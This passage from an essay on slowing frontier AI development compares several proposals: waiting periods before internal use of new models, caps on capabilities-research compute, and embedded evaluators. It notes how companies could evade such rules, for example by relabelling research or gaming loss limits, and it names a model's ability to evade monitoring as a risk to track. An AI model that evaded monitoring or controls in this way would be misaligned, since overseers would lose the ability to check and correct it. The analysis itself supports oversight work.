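| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Later milestones are delayed by more than the wait itself because the losses build up. Weaker assistants take longer to find the next improvement, which then also reaches researchers late. A 14-day wait slows progress more than a six-week training delay because the wait applies to every new model, while the training delay happens only once.

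Lifland's figures assume that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. He calls this assumption generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". As with full safety reviews, a series of small upgrades could therefore avoid the wait unless the rule counted their combined gain.

In the 95-day example, a 60-day wait covers the first round of testing and half the repairs, and a 90-day wait covers nearly everything. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers less than a third of the first round, though it is a large improvement on the 24-hour check before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. But training continues during the wait, and Anthropic's recent internal models came about six weeks apart. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be ready before staff could use the last one for research, and safety staff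 would often have two models to examine at once.

### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean would limit the computing a company uses to improve capabilities, which is the largest share of its total. The company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

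In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, and 4% each for other research and for filters against misuse. Most of the rest is idle. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

A company can't avoid a cap of this kind by making each run smaller, because the cap applies to the total compute used. But the cap weakens as experiments need less compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its research compute. If methods kept getting six times more efficient each year, the company could run as many experiments as before after about ten months. It would probably take longer, because methods would improve more slowly with fewer experiments, but the cap would still have to fall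 over time to keep the same effect.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, but admit they have no crisp definition. An alignment experiment that produces a more reliable assistant could be classified either way. If the auditor counted all such experiments as capabilities research, a cap meant to make room for safety work would also restrict some of that work.

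Like a delayed release, each of these measures stores up progress for later. A limit on loss stores up better pretraining methods, which a rival could steal or a company that broke the agreement could use to catch up very quickly. A compute cap stores up chips, and a waiting period stores up finished models. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would work much better if companies also restricted pretraining research. They add that stored progress makes a delay harmful only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good.

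### What embedded evaluators add

These rules depend on facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether a company has manipulated its loss, put a new model to work during the waiting period or labelled capabilities research as something else. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, could check them. Amodei's legislation would have them judge whether safety practices are adequate and confirm that the company follows them. Kaplan also wants them to test the strongest unreleased models.

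Evaluators of this kind can reduce the time that safety work loses to other delays, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. An evaluator who is already inside doesn't have to wait for access or finish within a few days of a launch. They can also follow a model through training instead of seeing only the final version.

The first arrangements are voluntary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared six METR staff, who have employee-like access, to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each agreement has a defined scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

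METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and produced the best available estimate of how much the company had accelerated. But Anthropic made redactions, so rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's summary. Evaluators also have no power to stop a training run. Amodei's plan would let the government block training, internal use and public releases. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over the government's decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.

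An agreement between companies needs verification as much as it needs a limit, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays on pacing name no outside verifier.

### Political objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The charge has some merit, because the head of a leading developer outlined the plan, and large companies can afford risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

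Other parts of Anthropic's position fit less well with the charge that it mainly wants protection. McCandlish says a threshold of 1e25 FLOP would cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to be liable for harm even when they comply with federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. This doesn't show that the rules would be fair to small developers, which depends on who has to follow them.

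Commercial motives may play a part even without capture. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a costly race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the 14-day wait and the training delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so investors evidently didn't expect the measures to harm the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the estimate that the training delay slows progress by only a few days.

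Other critics think the measures are far too weak. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", and worries that its attempt to lead by example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

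Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes it is infeasible, could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would deprive the world of great benefits. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his own proposals would not provide that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait would add 126 days, about a third of a year.

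Some people who want to slow AI down oppose relying on any single limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica would track how much of the work AI does, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as the usual measures of performance. Progress that didn't show up in one measure could then show up in another. But companies would have to agree on several thresholds instead of one, and on what to do when the measures conflicted.

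Larsen and colleagues would rather start with an imperfect limit than wait for a complete set. They support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add limits on RL and close loopholes later. Their main worry is that a limit on loss might replace stronger measures, but they think the benefit of having a real standard probably outweighs that risk.
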